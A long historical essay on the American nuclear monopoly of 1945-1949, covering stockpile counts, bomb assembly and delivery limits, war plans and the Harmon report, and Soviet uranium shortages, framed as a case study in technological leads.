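# The American Nuclear Monopoly of 1945–1949 and What It Shows About Technological Leads

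## The monopoly in outline, and what lead, speed and offense dominance mean

The American nuclear monopoly was the period when only the United States had atomic bombs. It began on 16 July 1945, when the United States exploded the first nuclear device in the New Mexico desert, and ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its first in Kazakhstan. In those four years and six weeks, the two countries neither fought a war with each other nor reached an agreement to control the weapon. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin uses the period as a test case for technological forecasting, including forecasts of artificial general intelligence.

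### From Trinity to Joe-1

The Manhattan Project, a wartime programme of the United States, Britain and Canada, carried out the July 1945 explosion, code-named Trinity. On 6 August an American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima, and on 9 August another dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. Japan surrendered on 15 August. By then the United States had almost no bombs left. The Brookings Institution's tabulation *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists only one more from the wartime programme.

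On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945), chaired by Stalin, set up a Special Committee to build a Soviet bomb under Lavrenty Beria, his security chief. The order covered uranium prospecting at home and in Eastern Europe, the industry to process the uranium, the bomb itself, and foreign intelligence on all of these. Soviet physicists had already worked on a bomb during the war, so the order expanded an existing effort.

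Diplomacy started almost as early, in November 1945, when President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that no single nation could in fact have a monopoly of atomic weapons. The following March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed an international authority that would itself run the dangerous parts of the industry. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a rival proposal in an address that the International Panel on Fissile Materials dates to 19 June. The talks had stalled by the end of the year.

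In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and canal routes to the western sectors of Berlin. Stalin began the blockade knowing that only his opponents had the bomb. The western allies supplied the city by air until he lifted the blockade in May 1949.

The Soviet test followed on 29 August. Americans called it Joe-1, after Stalin. The Soviet government did not announce it, and the United States learned of it when an air-sampling flight over the Northern Pacific returned with radioactive traces on its filters. According to William Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, this was the American detection system's 112th alert; earthquakes and other natural events had set off the previous 111. Truman told the public on 23 September. In his statement (Truman Library, 1949), he said that his government had always taken a foreign bomb into account,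 and he again called for international control. But his analysts had expected the test one to four years later than it happened, according to Burr.

### What a bomb needs

An atomic bomb works by fission. When a neutron strikes a suitable heavy nucleus, the nucleus splits, releasing energy and more neutrons, usually two for uranium (Gosling, *The Manhattan Project*, 2010). If both neutrons split further nuclei, the number of fissions doubles at each step. About eighty doublings, which take roughly a millionth of a second, split something like a kilogram of material, enough to destroy a city. The reaction keeps growing only if the piece of metal is so large that too few neutrons escape through its surface to stop it. The smallest amount that meets this condition is called the critical mass.

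Natural uranium cannot explode in this way because more than 99 percent of it is uranium-238, which does not sustain the reaction. Only 0.7 percent is the useful variety, or isotope, uranium-235, so a bomb programme starts with a great deal of ore. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* treats uranium as indispensable for making explosives on any serious scale, which is why controlling it seemed promising.

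Two routes lead from the ore to fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium used in a bomb. The first is enrichment. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their small difference in weight. In gaseous diffusion, the method of the largest American plant, pumps push a uranium gas against porous barriers, and the lighter molecules pass through slightly more often. The molecules weigh 349 and 352 units, so one barrier can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of at most √(352/349), or 1.0043. Going from 0.7 percent uranium-235 to the roughly 90 percent suited to a bomb means multiplying that ratio by about 1,280. Even with perfect barriers, this takes more than 1,600 stages in a row.

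The other route makes plutonium. Inside a nuclear reactor, some of the common uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns, in steps, into plutonium. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can extract it from the used fuel, but the fuel is so radioactive that they have to work by remote control behind heavy shielding. This route needs no enrichment plant, but it needs large reactors, very pure materials and a kind of chemical works that nobody had built before the war.

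A state with fissile material still needs a design that brings the metal together before the reaction blows it apart. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, as in a gun. The Nagasaki bomb used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium, which was much harder to get right. The state also needs an aircraft to carry the bomb. The American military modified 46 B-29 bombers for the project and trained a special unit to fly them. Brookings leaves the cost of that work out of the total below.

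| Part of the Manhattan Project | Cost to end of 1945 (million dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium enrichment) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants (a back-up for the reactors) | 27 | 1% |

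The diffusion plant at Oak Ridge alone cost nearly seven times as much as Los Alamos. By 1945 Oak Ridge had about 75,000 inhabitants and Los Alamos about 6,000, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) concludes from the project's accounts that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. He explains Germany's failure to build a bomb in a similar way, since its physicists were not very far behind in their understanding but the country never came close to an industrial programme.

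The American project probably cost more than a second country would have to spend. According to the Nuclear Museum, Leslie Groves, the general in charge, ordered work on all the possible methods at once rather than waiting to find the most efficient one. A rival that knew plutonium worked could pursue it first. But even with a blueprint of the bomb, it would still need ore, reactors and a chemical works.

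### Leads and speeds

The word "lead" can refer to two quantities, which can move in opposite directions. A lead in time is the number of years until the rival has the weapon. A lead in stock is how many more usable weapons the leader has than the rival. In July 1945 the American lead in time was a little over four years, although nobody could know that then, and by August 1948 it was down to one year. The lead in stock began at almost nothing and was larger on the day of Joe-1, the first Soviet nuclear test, than at any earlier point in the monopoly. The United States still had a lead in stock after the test, because a single test device did not give the Soviet Union an arsenal.

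Here, having the weapon means having tested one successfully. The Soviet Union acquired a stockpile, and aircraft that could carry it to American cities, later. Gordin finds that most forecasters of the time were vague about which of these events they were forecasting.

Conversion speed is how fast the leader turns a first success into weapons it can deliver. Plant output, trained assembly teams, aircrews and bases all limit it, and a government can let all of them run down after a war. In January 1947, nearly a year and a half into the monopoly, a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the American programme. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan 1972), the commission's official history, describes what the commission inherited as little more than the remnants of the wartime organisation and its facilities.

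Catch-up speed is how fast the rival closes the gap. Joe-1 came four years and nine days after Stalin's decree. Gordin puts the American effort at three and a half years. By this rough measure, the Soviet Union was no faster than the United States had been, even though it had wartime research and stolen information to build on. The American lead in time was about as long as it takes to build a bomb industry, because the Soviet Union began its all-out effort only after the American one had succeeded.

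A long lead in time is worth little if the state is slow to convert it into weapons. A state with a four-year lead that takes three years to build a serious arsenal has one year left to use it.

### What a single bomber proves

Offense dominance means that attacking is cheaper or easier than defending. It depends partly on cost, or whether a defender must spend more than a dollar to offset a dollar of attacking force. It also depends on whether a state does better by striking first with the forces it already has. Much of the literature holds that offensive advantage leads to arms races and to wars that begin because each side fears waiting. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* disputes the simple version of this view. In its model of two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack, a strong defensive advantage is best for both, but a middling balance can be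 worse than a strong offensive advantage.

The atomic bomb looked like an extreme case of offense dominance. Bernard Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, an early and influential essay on nuclear strategy, pointed out that before 1945 bombing had taken effect over long campaigns, which gave the defender time to wear the attacker down. Suppose a defence shoots down one bomber in ten on every mission. A force without replacements then loses more than half its aircraft in seven missions, and a conventional campaign may well collapse. But if ten bombers attack a city with an atomic bomb in each, even a defence that shoots down nine in ten leaves about a 65 percent chance that at least one gets through.

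But that attack uses up ten bombs. If the attacker can spare only one, with the other nine aircraft as decoys, the chance of success drops to 10 percent. For a state with a small stock, the offense's advantage depends heavily on how many bombs it can risk losing.

People often confuse two claims about the bomb. The first is that a single bomber that gets through destroys a city. Hiroshima is strong evidence for this, though a critic of Brodie's school at the Hoover Institution objects that Hiroshima and Nagasaki were flimsily built and had taken no precautions, and that a bomb of that size may do little to a hardened target. The second claim is that the side with the bomb wins the war. That requires enough bombs and aircraft within range, crews who can find their targets, and an enemy that gives up when its cities burn. Hiroshima is much weaker evidence for this claim, because Japan was already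 "an essentially defeated enemy", as the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer put it in a phrase Brodie quotes. Brodie had no doubt that strategic bombing could be decisive, but he thought the bombing of Germany had worked mainly through its effect on the ground campaigns, and in a war with the Soviet Union the ground campaign would have been the hard part.

Brodie's better-known argument is that an attacker who expects atomic bombs in return will find no victory worthwhile, and that a good chance of retaliation is enough to deter. Such deterrence did not yet protect the Soviet Union, which had no atomic bombs. Brodie wrote that having the bomb without fearing retaliation in kind would encourage aggression, and he thought other powers could take comfort mainly from America's reputation and its evident weariness of war. His reasoning implies that using the bomb, or threatening to, should have been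 most advantageous during the monopoly, which he expected to be short.

A short monopoly also gave the United States a reason to bargain. Barnard and colleagues warned that the American advantage would disappear and might even reverse once other states had the bomb, since a country reluctant to start wars would be badly placed in a contest of surprise attacks. Frederick Dunn described an obstacle to agreement in the introduction to *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), by Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues. States would have to give up the bomb voluntarily, and a state that secretly cheated would gain more as more of the others kept their word.

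The United States was thus the only country with atomic weapons, and it had good reason to think its monopoly would end. Why did a four-year lead in so destructive a weapon bring neither victory nor an agreement to control it?

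## What the American arsenal could and could not do

For most of its four-year monopoly, the United States had very few bombs. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official counts. The government kept the counts for 1949 and after secret until 1993, but those up to 1948 were public earlier.

| Year | Weapons in stock | Built | Retired | Total yield (kilotons) | Average yield (kilotons) | Rival series |
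|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 180 | 20 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 260 | 20 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 6 | 1,250 | 25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 3 | 4,190 | 25 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 135 | 9,530 | 32 | – |

A kiloton is the explosive energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Nagasaki bomb released about twenty kilotons. The United States had built 179 weapons by the 1949 count, 123 of them in the final year.

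### Which day the counts refer to

The department gives a year for each count but no day, which matters when the stock more than triples between one count and the next. The most likely day is 30 June, which was then the end of the government's fiscal year. Germain (1991), in *The Evolution of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Design*, a history written at Los Alamos, notes that the early counts are usually quoted as of 30 June, but thinks the 2 for 1945 is more probably from 31 December. Norris, Cochran and Arkin, in *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, also date the 13 weapons of 1947 to the end of June. For 1962 onward, the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* explicitly dates its counts to the end of the fiscal year. The 170 for 1949 is therefore probably the stock two months before Joe-1. At the following year's rate of growth, the United States would have had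 around 190 bombs on the day of the test.

The mid-year date also explains the rival series in the last column, which still circulates. It comes from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that published its own estimates in works such as *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*. Each figure is the average of two neighbouring official counts, rounded up where there is a half. The 235 for 1949, for example, is the average of 170 and 299, rounded up from 234.5. All five figures fit this pattern, which is very unlikely to be chance. Somebody seems to have averaged successive June counts to estimate the stock at the end of each calendar year.

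The method is reasonable from 1946 on, though it gives slightly too high a number whenever production is speeding up. It fails for 1945 because it treats the 2 as a count for June 1945, when no bomb existed. The 6 bombs often quoted for the end of 1945 probably result from this error. The series relies on counts that were secret until 1993, though people sometimes mistake it for an older estimate that the official counts replaced. An estimate that really was older, made by Norris and colleagues in the mid-1980s, was much further off, putting the stock at seven hundred by 1950, more than twice the official figure.

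Even the official counts overstate what was ready for use, because a "weapon" in the stockpile was a set of parts. In April 1947 the United States had no assembled bombs and may have had enough parts for only seven.

### Why the stock grew so slowly

Between the end of 1945 and the middle of 1947 the stock grew by eleven weapons, although the wartime plants were still standing.

One reason is that nobody had decided how many bombs to build. Congress was debating who should own the plants, and the United Nations was discussing international control, which might have taken the bombs out of American hands. According to James Abrahamson's essay on the army's first bomb assembly teams, Groves at first put off long-range planning while he waited for Congress to pass a law. In January 1946 he gave up waiting and wrote to Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor as director of Los Alamos, that he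 would have to make plans that would partly commit whoever took over from him.

Most of the well-known scientists left Los Alamos in 1945, and Hewlett and Duncan describe what remained as a shell of the wartime laboratory, with dilapidated temporary buildings and intolerable housing. In February 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists under Oppenheimer, reviewed progress in the seventeen months since a wartime panel had set out the opportunities for research. The laboratories had not seriously explored new weapons, and nobody had built a new reactor. Oppenheimer was reluctant to rank reactors for electric power below weapons. The physicist Enrico Fermi argued that the international situation left no choice, and he asked for more plutonium and a test of the existing bombs. Most members sided with Fermi, though Hewlett and Duncan write that they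 did so more from duty than enthusiasm.

Fissile material was also short. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the country appeared in early 1947 to have barely enough uranium ore to sustain even a small output of bombs. The wartime reactors at Hanford, the only large source of plutonium, had graphite cores that swelled under neutron bombardment, and nobody yet knew how long the cores would last. According to Abrahamson, it seemed for a time that technical difficulties would force at least a partial closure.

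A long closure of the Hanford reactors would have stopped the stock from growing, and the United States could also have lost the use of bombs it had already built. At the centre of each plutonium core was an initiator, a walnut-sized ball of polonium and beryllium. When the implosion crushed it, it released the neutrons that started the chain reaction at the right moment. Polonium has a half-life of only about four months, so less than a fifth of it is left after a year. Plutonium made in 1945 was still good in 1949, but technicians had to keep testing the initiators and replacing the weak ones, which required new polonium from Hanford.

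Other parts also held back production. Norris and colleagues list high-explosive castings among the critical shortages. Acceptable new castings did not arrive until April 1947, and the first production model of the Nagasaki bomb, the Mark III, entered the stockpile that month.

The bombs, which Bradbury later called "lousy," each took a team of scientists about a week to assemble. The Nagasaki type, known as Fat Man, weighed more than 10,000 pounds, and its explosive sphere consisted of 64 heavy blocks in two layers. The firing system ran on batteries like those in pre-war cars. They took 24 hours to charge and needed recharging after three days. The crew had to take off the bomb's outer casing to recharge them, and had to replace them after the second charge. The radar that set off the bomb at the right height was adapted from a fighter plane's tail-warning set, and the crew tested each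 one by taking it up in a small aircraft. They could insert the plutonium only near the end of assembly, because its heat would soften the explosive around it within hours.

The United States could not keep a reserve of finished bombs. Preparing the stock for use would have taken days of skilled work, and by 1946 most of the people who had done it before had left.

### What the Sandstone tests changed

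In April and May 1948 the United States exploded three nuclear devices at Eniwetok, an atoll in the Pacific, in a series called Operation Sandstone. The tests were meant to get more out of scarce fissile material.

One improvement was the composite core, which combined plutonium with enriched uranium in an implosion bomb. The Nagasaki bomb had used only plutonium, while the enriched uranium from Oak Ridge went into gun-type bombs, which used it inefficiently because they did not compress it. Germain gives the rule that uniform compression reduces the critical mass by the square of the compression, so metal squeezed to twice its normal density has a quarter of the critical mass. Composite cores allowed Hanford's plutonium to supply more bombs and made the larger, cheaper stocks of uranium much more useful.

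The other improvement was levitation. In the Nagasaki bomb, the heavy metal around the core rested directly against it. A levitated design leaves a gap between them, so the explosive can accelerate the metal before it strikes the core. A swung hammer drives a nail better than one pressed against it for the same reason. Norris and colleagues put the gain at 75 percent more yield from the same amount of fissile material. Designers could use this gain to produce a bigger explosion or to make more bombs with less material in each.

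The dates only partly support the common claim that Sandstone caused the sudden growth of the arsenal. The stock had already risen from 13 to 50 by the end of June 1948, only weeks after the last test. Better castings and a first batch of composite cores, which entered the stock by the end of 1947, are more likely causes of that rise. The Mark IV, which was the first mass-produced bomb and was built around both improvements, went into production in March 1949, less than six months before Joe-1. The average yield was still about 25 kilotons that summer, so either most bombs still had the older cores or the designers were already using the savings to make more bombs. Sandstone's full effect came after the monopoly ended. Of the 170 weapons in the 1949 count, the United States retired or converted up to 135 within a year, while building 264 others.

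### Getting a bomb to its target

The arsenal also depended on aircraft, and the number that could carry atomic bombs fell after the war. The wartime project had modified 46 B-29 bombers to carry one bomb each. According to *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026), by 1947 the Strategic Air Command, which the Army Air Forces had set up the year before for long-range bombing, had 22 bombers that could carry one. The command had half its intended manpower, and only two of the 55 groups in the whole air force were rated fit for operations. The command also had no bombs of its own, because the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held them. When the war ended, the navy had no aircraft that could carry a Fat Man bomb.

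In August 1946 Bradbury told Groves that the country's greatest atomic weakness was the lack of an organisation that could assemble a bomb at short notice. He thought it would take longer to collect and train a crew than to produce the missing parts. Groves had already begun to create such an organisation at Sandia Base in New Mexico, under Colonel Gilbert Dorland, an engineer. Dorland had about sixty young officers, none of whom had studied atomic energy. He divided the work among three teams, for the nuclear core, the electrical systems and the explosive sphere, so that each officer had less to learn and the teams could work at the same time. Practice and pre-tested components cut assembly time from days to hours.

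The first full trial away from base came in November 1947. The unit loaded the parts of six bombs and a portable building into aircraft and flew a long, roundabout route to Wendover Field in Utah, which stood in for an overseas base. It assembled the bombs there, and B-29s carried them on simulated missions. One aircraft dropped its bomb, without a nuclear core, on a test range in California, and the explosive went off at the correct height. More than two years after Hiroshima, the armed forces had shown that they could prepare a handful of bombs in the field. But Abrahamson estimates that an effective force needed a few dozen assembly teams. Monthly exercises began only in mid-1948.

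Bases were another difficulty. A B-29 could fly about 2,000 miles out and return, which was not enough to attack the Soviet Union from the United States. It needed airfields in Europe, the Middle East or Asia, with a climate-controlled, electrically grounded building that had steady power. One of the first plans, Pincher, relied on bases in Britain, Egypt and India. Frank Everest, an air force general, conceded that there would not soon be enough planes to use all the bases on the planners' charts. For some targets in a later plan, Broiler, air force leaders privately accepted that crews would have to fly one-way missions. The B-36 could reach the Soviet Union from Alaska, but its atomic version did not enter service until the end of the monopoly.

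Crews who reached the target area might still not have found the target. By 1947 the air force had a list of more than 5,000 potential targets, 4,000 of them industrial sites in the Soviet Union, but many were no longer worth attacking or impossible to locate. Crews' target folders contained old and often inaccurate photographs and data. To fill the gaps, the air force questioned former soldiers in Germany, Austria and Japan who had fought against the Soviet Union. Battle writes that the United States had no spies inside the Soviet Union before 1949. In October 1948 the head of the navy, Admiral Louis Denfeld, told his colleagues that he doubted whether unescorted bombers could get through strong defences to targets "whose locations are not accurately known". Denfeld was competing with the air force for money, but Battle thinks he was close to the truth.

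Denfeld made the remark in the same month that General Curtis LeMay took over the Strategic Air Command. LeMay dismissed its senior officers and replaced them mainly with men who had flown under him in the Pacific, but the command took several years to become as proficient as its later reputation suggests. Battle calls the American atomic force of the whole period largely a paper tiger. That is fair for 1946 and 1947 but too strong for the summer of 1949, when the air force could draw on 170 bombs and far more aircraft. Germain counts 264 nuclear-capable aircraft by July 1950.

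### Bombs wanted and bombs held

The first estimate of how many bombs the country needed dates from 15 September 1945, a month after Japan's surrender. Lauris Norstad, a general on the staff of the Army Air Forces, sent Groves a study that set the minimum at 123 bombs and the ideal at 466.

The planners listed 66 Soviet cities that together produced 95 percent of the country's aircraft, 97 percent of its tanks and 95 percent of its refined oil, and they gave 15 of these cities first priority. They thought three well-placed bombs would disable a modern city of any size. Ten of the 15 would need three bombs each, four would need two and one would need only one, for a total of 39. They added ten bombs for bases that an enemy might seize in the western hemisphere and ten for cutting off battlefields at places like the Suez Canal, bringing the total to 59.

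They then allowed for failure by assuming that 35 percent of the bombs would be lost on the way, more than the 28 percent that the Eighth Air Force had lost on its worst single mission over Germany. They expected about three-quarters of the remaining bombs to fall close enough to their targets. That gives a success rate of about 48 percent, and 59 divided by 0.48 is 123. The same steps for all 66 cities, with up to six bombs for the largest, give 466.

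Groves (1945), in *Correspondence (“Top Secret”) of the Manhattan Engineer District, 1942-1946*, called the Army Air Forces' numbers excessive. He saw no need to flatten a whole city to destroy its usefulness, and pointed out that Hiroshima no longer existed as a city although much of its area had escaped total destruction. If each city required only one successful bomb, the Army Air Forces' own method would give totals of 73 and 179 bombs. The American stockpile did not reach even the lower total until the last full year of the monopoly.

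The answer thus depends heavily on one judgement about how much destruction is enough. Norris (2013) goes further in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, arguing that the numbers of weapons the American military declared essential were arbitrary throughout the nuclear age. His examples are mostly bombers and missiles from later decades. The 1945 request was not arbitrary in the same way, because the planners showed their calculations, but a reasonable critic could justify cutting it by more than half with a page of argument.

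Later planners asked for different numbers. In 1947 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, put the need at about 400 bombs, the same number Abrahamson gives for defeating the Soviet Union. The war plans called for fewer at first, and the number grew with the stockpile. The table gives the figures historians usually cite for the plans Halfmoon, Trojan and Offtackle.

| Date | Request or plan | Bombs | Cities | Official stock |
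|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Army Air Forces, minimum | 123 | 15 | 2 (December 1945) |
| September 1945 | Army Air Forces, ideal | 466 | 66 | 2 (December 1945) |
| 1947 | Joint Chiefs' requirement | about 400 | – | 13 (June 1947) |
| Autumn 1947 | Broiler | 34 | 24 | 13 (June 1947) |
| Spring 1948 | Halfmoon | 50 | 20 | 50 (June 1948) |
| December 1948 | Trojan | 133 | 70 | between 50 and 170 |
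| December 1949 | Offtackle | 220, plus 72 in reserve | 104 | between 170 and 299 |

Broiler's planners meant to drop seven of their 34 bombs on Moscow. They expected to have at least 100 bombs, so they assumed the air force could repeat the attack if the first one did not stop Soviet war industry. The United States had only about fifty in June 1948, when the Berlin blockade began.

Planners could make such a mistake because few people knew the real number of bombs. When Oppenheimer's committee asked for it in February 1947, David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, agreed to give it only orally and to within 20 percent, and the members closed their notebooks before they heard it. According to Battle, the officers who planned the bombing learned little about the weapons until the end of 1947. Truman seems to have learned the true state of the stockpile only in 1947,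 and a witness remembered him looking "grim and gray". As late as 1949 Brien McMahon, the senator who had written the law on atomic energy, asked in a speech whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reproduces his complaint that only the commissioners, high-ranking officers and a few others knew.

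### The Harmon report

The planners had a theory of how atomic bombs might win a war if the air force could deliver them. In *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000), the historian and army officer Gian Gentile argues that they did not regard the atomic bomb as revolutionary. They took over the strategy of the bombing campaigns against Germany and Japan, which was to destroy the enemy's factories and refineries until the enemy lost both the ability and the will to fight. Gentile reads the plans of these years as aimed first at winning a war and second at deterring one.

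In October 1948 Secretary of Defense James Forrestal asked for a test of this theory. The Joint Chiefs gave the task to six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the air force. Their report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort Resulting from the Strategic Air Offensive* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 12 May 1949), examined the opening phase of Trojan, a planned attack on 70 urban areas over about thirty days.

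The officers' instructions made the problem easier than it would have been in a war. They had to assume that every bomb in the plan would reach its target area, because another study was examining the chances of delivery. They also had to accept the existing intelligence on Soviet industry. One copy of the Harmon report has the expected bombing accuracy blacked out, but another copy gives it as a circular error of 3,000 feet, so half the bombs would land within that distance of the aiming point. By the usual formula for such errors, about 61 percent would land within 3,500 feet, whereas the planners of 1945 had counted on more than 75 percent.

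Under these assumptions, the committee expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The attack could kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure or otherwise harm 4 million more, out of 28 million in the target cities. Oil refining would suffer most, and aviation fuel would soon run critically short. The industrial loss would be temporary, and how long it lasted would depend on Soviet repairs and further attacks.

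The committee did not expect the bombing to make the Soviet Union surrender or to critically weaken the leadership's hold on the people. The officers thought most citizens would see it as proof of what Soviet propaganda had told them about foreign powers, and would become more willing to fight. A minority might hope for liberation, but only quick action by Allied armies and propagandists could make use of that hope.

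The committee also concluded that the Red Army's ability to advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East "would not be seriously impaired" by the attack. Soviet forces would go to war with the tanks, ammunition and fuel they already had. The loss of factories and refineries would affect them later, as stocks ran down, but the committee could not say when because it did not know how large the stocks were. American intelligence expected the heaviest Soviet fighting on land in roughly the first ninety days. By the end of that period, the Soviet Union might already have overrun most of Western Europe.

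If only 48 percent of the bombs had arrived, as the Army Air Forces had assumed in 1945, and damage had fallen in proportion, the industrial loss would have been 14 to 19 percent. This estimate is rough because the first bombs on a city do more damage than the last. But the Harmon report warned that its conclusions would need to be reconsidered if fewer bombs got through. Even the full 2.7 million deaths would have been about a tenth of what the Soviet Union had suffered in the war against Germany, which it had won. That comparison is also imperfect, because the earlier deaths were spread over four years and the atomic attack would have taken one month.

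The Joint Chiefs broadly accepted the conclusions but added reservations. They expected much heavier damage to selected industries such as oil than the overall figure suggested, and they thought that so much destruction in so short a time would slow recovery considerably. They considered the psychological findings informed opinions on a matter that nobody could settle. These points are reasonable, particularly the last, because the findings drew on interviews with experts and reading about Russian history and character. Neither is strong evidence of how people would behave under a kind of attack that only Japan had experienced.

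In the same report, the six officers nevertheless judged the bomb the only means of doing rapid and serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and they expected its early use to reduce Allied casualties greatly. They recommended every reasonable effort to prepare for delivering as many bombs as possible. They still believed that armies would have to win a war with the Soviet Union.

### In what sense the attacker had the advantage

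The bomb clearly favoured the attacker in a raid on a single city, since two bombers in three would have got through even at the pessimistic loss rate of 1945. But Soviet air defences could have quickly depleted a small stockpile. At a success rate of 48 percent, about six of the thirteen bombs in the stockpile in mid-1947 would have reached their targets, enough for two cities at the planners' figure of three bombs per city.

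In the wider war, attack was easier than defence for both sides. The United States could burn Soviet cities, which the Soviet Union could not fully protect, but it could not stop the Red Army from taking cities in Western Europe. Battle counts 175 Soviet divisions in 1948 and another 75 from Eastern Europe, against fewer than 20 in the West. American planners thought the Red Army could reach the Rhine within a day.

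A Soviet ground offensive could also weaken the American air offensive, because the bombers needed overseas bases. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to use the first weeks of a war to seize or neutralise the places from which it could be bombed, including Britain and the Middle East. Every airfield lost would have put more targets out of reach of the B-29s.

American officers also saw an advantage in striking first. The board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, another Pacific atoll, concluded that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence against a surprise atomic attack. Some officers took this as a reason to attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb. But the arsenal of the monopoly years was badly suited to a surprise attack. The president would have had to transfer the bombs from civilian custody, and crews would have had to fly them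 in parts to foreign airfields and assemble them there before the batteries ran down. These preparations would have taken days and required the agreement of at least one other government, and the raids would then have lasted about a month.

The bomb was therefore much better suited to punishing a Soviet invasion of Western Europe than to stopping one. Whether that was enough to deter Stalin depended on how many bombs he believed the Americans had, and on whether he thought taking Western Europe was worth losing perhaps a third of his industry.

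## How the Soviet Union built its bomb

While the United States slowly built its arsenal, the Soviet Union was building mines, reactors and a chemical works. Its physicists had understood the principle of a chain reaction since 1940, but they had almost no uranium. Until about 1948, the supply of uranium determined how soon they could test a bomb, and faster work on anything else would have made little difference to the date.

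### A laboratory short of uranium

Before the war, Soviet geologists had looked for uranium mainly as a source of radium. Almost all the deposits they knew of were in and around the Fergana Valley in Central Asia, and the ore was poor and scattered. According to Mellor's *Soviet uranium boosters* (2021), the government would not pay for mining until uranium had a practical use, but scientists needed uranium to find one. By the end of 1940, the scientists had 1.5 tons of uranium.

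The German invasion of June 1941 stopped most of this work. In September 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad and while Soviet agents were reporting on foreign bomb research, the State Defense Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume it. The academy founded Laboratory No. 2 in Moscow on 12 April 1943 under Igor Kurchatov, a 40-year-old physicist. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) gives the laboratory's staff in 1944 as about 100, including support workers.

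Kurchatov chose plutonium as his main route to a bomb in 1943, after learning that Fermi had started a reactor in Chicago. This meant the first bomb did not have to wait for an enrichment plant. But an experimental reactor would need about 50 tons of very pure uranium, and a production reactor about three times as much. Soviet metallurgists made their first kilogram of the metal in late 1944.

The mines could not supply such amounts. In *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, the economist Vladimir Shamberg (2001) writes that donkeys, and sometimes camels, carried ore down mountain paths in the Pamirs. In April 1945 the mines had 565 workers, including those still building them. By then the government had handed uranium mining to the NKVD, Beria's security police, which also ran the prison camps. In May 1945 Kurchatov's laboratory had about seven tons of uranium oxide. He wrote in 1946 that until that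 month there had been no hope of building a uranium-graphite reactor, because he could not expect the necessary 100 tons of uranium before 1948.

Chernyshev (2025), a physicist at the Russian weapons centre in Sarov, concludes that an earlier decision to speed up the project would hardly have produced a bomb sooner. Mellor partly supports this, reporting that a search of Central Asia in 1943 and 1944 found no new uranium deposits. But Shamberg calls the prospecting of those years very limited, and geologists later found more than fifty deposits in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, with reserves of 84,000 tons. A larger search might have found some of them sooner, if the Soviet Union could have spared the people while fighting for its survival.

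### The attempt to corner the world's ore

The American and British governments also saw that uranium was scarce, and they tried to keep other countries from getting it. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust, with Groves as chairman, to gain control of uranium and thorium outside their own territories. Thorium is another heavy metal from which a reactor can make fissile material. The most important source was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, whose best ore was more than half uranium oxide. Ore from Tiuia-Muiun, the oldest Soviet mine, contained between 0.14 and 4.52 percent. In September 1944 Belgium gave the two governments first claim on the Congo's uranium. Sweden, which had large deposits of low-grade ore, refused to sell them exclusive rights to it. By the end of 1945 Groves believed that the trust controlled about 97 percent of the world's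 uranium output.

The United States also tried to keep German uranium out of Soviet hands. In March 1945 American bombers wrecked the Auer company's plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, which had made uranium metal for the German project and lay in the future Soviet zone. In April an American team removed about 1,100 tons of ore from Stassfurt before the Red Army took over the area.

In 1943 Groves made one exception to this policy and let the Soviet Union buy a few hundred kilograms of uranium compounds and ten kilograms of uranium metal in the United States. He thought a refusal would reveal American interest in uranium, and he hoped to trace the shipment to the Soviet research centre.

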